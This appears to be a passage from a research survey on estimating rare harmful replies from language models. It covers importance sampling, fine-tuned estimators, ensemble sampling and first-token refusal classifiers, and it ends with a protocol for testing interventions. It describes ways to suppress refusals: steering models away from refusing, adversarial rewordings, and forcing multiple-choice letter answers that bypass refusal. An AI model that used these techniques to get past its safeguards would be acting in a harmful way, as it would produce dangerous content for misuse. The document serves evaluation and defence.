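*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures of this kind for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The first is the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass to compute. The second is the probability of an informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. This also takes a single pass and gives higher figures, but it assumes an attacker can write the start of the reply. The third is the share of sampled replies that contain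 the word anywhere. Only the third can detect the same instructions in a different wording, but it takes far more computation.

### Estimating rarer failures

Calculating the risk exactly would mean including every possible reply. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that even GPT-2, a small early model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies. Most estimation methods therefore make the failure more common, then adjust the estimate to account for that change.

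In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of the problem by asking how often random inputs would make a chosen token the top prediction of a very small model. They used about 4 billion samples to measure the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. Methods that searched for inputs that produced the token did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations or logits, and both did better than plain sampling. The study covered only single-token outputs under greedy decoding, whereas a harmful reply usually takes many tokens.

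Search can also fail to find any input that triggers a token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this often happens with the rarest tokens, and the search then returns an estimate of zero. They also found that the best method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates matter. Their own method, which multiplies the chances of passing a series of easier thresholds, often did best when both mattered equally. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates are worse, as they are in a safety test.

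Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They steer the model away from refusing, sample replies from the steered version, and weight each harmful one by the probability of the whole reply under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. If the original model would write a reply with probability 0.0001 and the steered model with probability 0.01, that reply counts as 0.01 of a failure. The method can also steer only the first few tokens and use the original model for the rest, which keeps the two versions' reply probabilities closer together.

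These estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts. The comparison with direct sampling is weakest for the rarest failures, because a true rate of 0.1 per cent produces only about ten harmful replies in 10,000, which leaves a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. It also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful reply.

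Yang and colleagues instead change the weights, training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often without drifting too far from the original. They tested GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the simplest test, where a reply had to contain particular tokens, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling of the risk.

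Another approach leaves the model unchanged and draws more samples from prefixes that look dangerous. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals, group the partial replies, and copy or drop some so that each group has about the same number. Suppose that, of 100 partial replies with a weight of 0.01 each, one has started to comply. The software turns it into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0002 each, and keeps 50 of the refusing replies with a weight of 0.0198 each. If ten of the compliant copies end in harm and no other replies do, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2 per cent. The estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more.

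The best groupings used the model's internal state early in the reply and a harmfulness score later, when there was enough text to score. In one test on a story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, such a grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate, so a single run could be far off. In jailbreak tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the method estimated a rate of 0.31 per cent for a request about illegal goods, compared with 0.25 per cent from 10,000 direct samples.

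None of these methods shows what happens when users word a request differently. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst rewrite. Further direct sampling broadly confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimated risk produced harmful replies sooner.

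Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the worst case among a larger number of queries. They convert each query's failure probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extend the line to rarer queries. When they used 900 misuse queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works only if the later queries resemble the tested ones, so testing the original model can't replace testing the altered one.

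### First-token measures of refusal

The quickest way to test for refusal is to check how the reply begins. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this shortcut on WMDP questions without their answer options. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5 per cent of its refusals with "I", but only 1.7 per cent of its other replies. Qwen3-8B began 94.4 per cent of its refusals with "I" or "As", but only 0.8 per cent of its other replies.

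The shortcut is less reliable than these percentages suggest, because refusals were rare. Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies, so about 87 per cent of its replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen refused in only 375 of 29,344, so about 60 per cent of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which makes the link with "I" partly circular, and they would have counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer.

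*Do Stop Me Now* tests a classifier that uses the whole first-token distribution, so it needs no list of words. The dataset contains about 3,000 chats, each calling for a refusal, a greeting, a reply to thanks or an ordinary answer. The classifier assigned each chat to a class by comparing it with the three chats whose distributions were most similar. It classified 99.4 to 99.8 per cent of chats correctly for five open models, 97.9 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 97.4 per cent for GPT-4o. The last two return only the 20 most probable tokens.

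These scores mostly show that the first-token distribution separates blatantly harmful requests from ordinary ones. The researchers labeled every harmful request as a refusal, whatever the model wrote, and took most of the ordinary requests from a general instruction dataset. The test therefore doesn't show how well the classifier predicts whether the model will refuse borderline prompts.

The classifier can also confuse different reasons for declining. It placed harmless requests with missing information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, near the refusals. It did the same with a request for a cake recipe when the system prompt forbade giving one. For reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty block of thinking before taking the reading. This measures how the model would reply without thinking, but thinking can change the outcome.

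A list of refusal words misses refusals that are worded differently. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a model trained only on reasons for refusing answered a question about blowing up a house with "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which contains no stock refusal. High temperatures also replaced many stock openings with other refusals. A change in the first-token measure therefore can't show by itself that an intervention has weakened refusals, but it is a reason to read the full replies.

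### When the first token has to be a letter

Multiple-choice tests leave no room for the words that usually begin a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measured the effect by comparing two versions of the 3,668 WMDP questions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One version kept the four options and told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. The other removed the options and reworded any question that didn't make sense without them. The paper took the most probable token as the multiple-choice answer, and sampled eight or ten open-ended replies to each question at temperature 0.7.

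Llama refused in about 10 per cent of open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1 per cent. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost never refused, even on questions they had usually refused in open-ended form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they had never refused.

The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the change. The researchers tested this on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With just the question and its options, the probability of "I" as the first token was about 0.5. A sentence describing the task as multiple choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply only with a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the correct letter's probability to about 0.75. Three wordings gave similar results, as did moving the instruction between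 the system prompt and the user's message.

The format also changed Llama's internal state. On questions that the model usually refused, the state's similarity to a direction associated with refusal was 0.11 to 0.12 when the question was open-ended and about 0.035 when it was multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The researchers then switched off ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that promoted the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, and that of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Switching off random heads had little effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was small, and refusal didn't return in Qwen.

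A multiple-choice score can show that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether the model would refuse to explain it. Removing the refusal direction from Llama's internal state left its multiple-choice answers almost unchanged but made it less likely to begin its answers to open questions with a refusal. A developer who checked a steered or fine-tuned model only with multiple-choice questions could miss similar damage. The paper recommends testing with both formats. It tested only two 8-billion-parameter models, but it cites work by Chen and colleagues in which forced-choice versions of harmful requests bypassed refusals in 14 models.

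### A test protocol

The following tests would measure an intervention's damage and help to locate it.

1. Run the model with and without the intervention on the same prompts, and compare the outcomes in pairs. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 76 per cent, because 8 per cent of answers become wrong and 4 per cent become right. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.1 points for the paired comparison and 3.6 points if the tester ignores the pairing. A second run of the original model with different seeds shows how many outcomes change without any intervention.

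2. Match interventions by what they achieve, such as the detection rate of a watermark or the size of a steering effect, and test several strengths. Otherwise a method may look safer only because it is weaker. The strength also affects which positions suffer.

3. Use several random seeds, and several keys for a watermark. One key can push many borderline prompts the same way, and more replies with that key won't average this out. The number of replies should depend on the smallest change that matters. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 independent replies with the intervention and 2,300 without it.

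4. Test harmful, harmless and borderline prompts together, in more than one wording, and let the model answer freely. An intervention that makes a model refuse more of everything looks like an improvement if all the prompts are harmful.

5. Score names, dates, numbers and other factual tokens separately from fluency, because a fluent answer can contain a wrong dose. Before the test, sort the questions by how much probability the original model gives the right answer. Otherwise, gains and losses among guesses can hide damage to facts that the model knew. Recording where each fact appears in the reply also helps to separate direct damage from prefix drift.

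6. Resample from the positions that the intervention disturbed. At the first token where a pair of replies differs, let the original model finish both prefixes many times. The difference in success rates estimates the harm from that one token. Then let the altered model finish them too, to see how much further harm comes from continued interference.

The last test can check the low-entropy claim directly, as long as the tester doesn't use entropy to choose the positions. The sample should include positions where the model was nearly certain, and the tester should force replacements there that the model would seldom choose. To estimate the damage at these positions, the tester multiplies the effect of each replacement by how much the intervention changes that replacement's probability. Ranking the positions by estimated damage shows whether a few of them account for most of it, and comparing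 that ranking with entropy shows whether selecting by entropy would have found them.

With 200 continuations from each prefix, the standard error of a difference is at most 5 percentage points. Fifty pairs of replies would then take 20,000 continuations from the original model alone. To reduce that number, a tester could start with the pairs whose outcomes changed and add a random sample of the others to check for damage that did not change the outcome.
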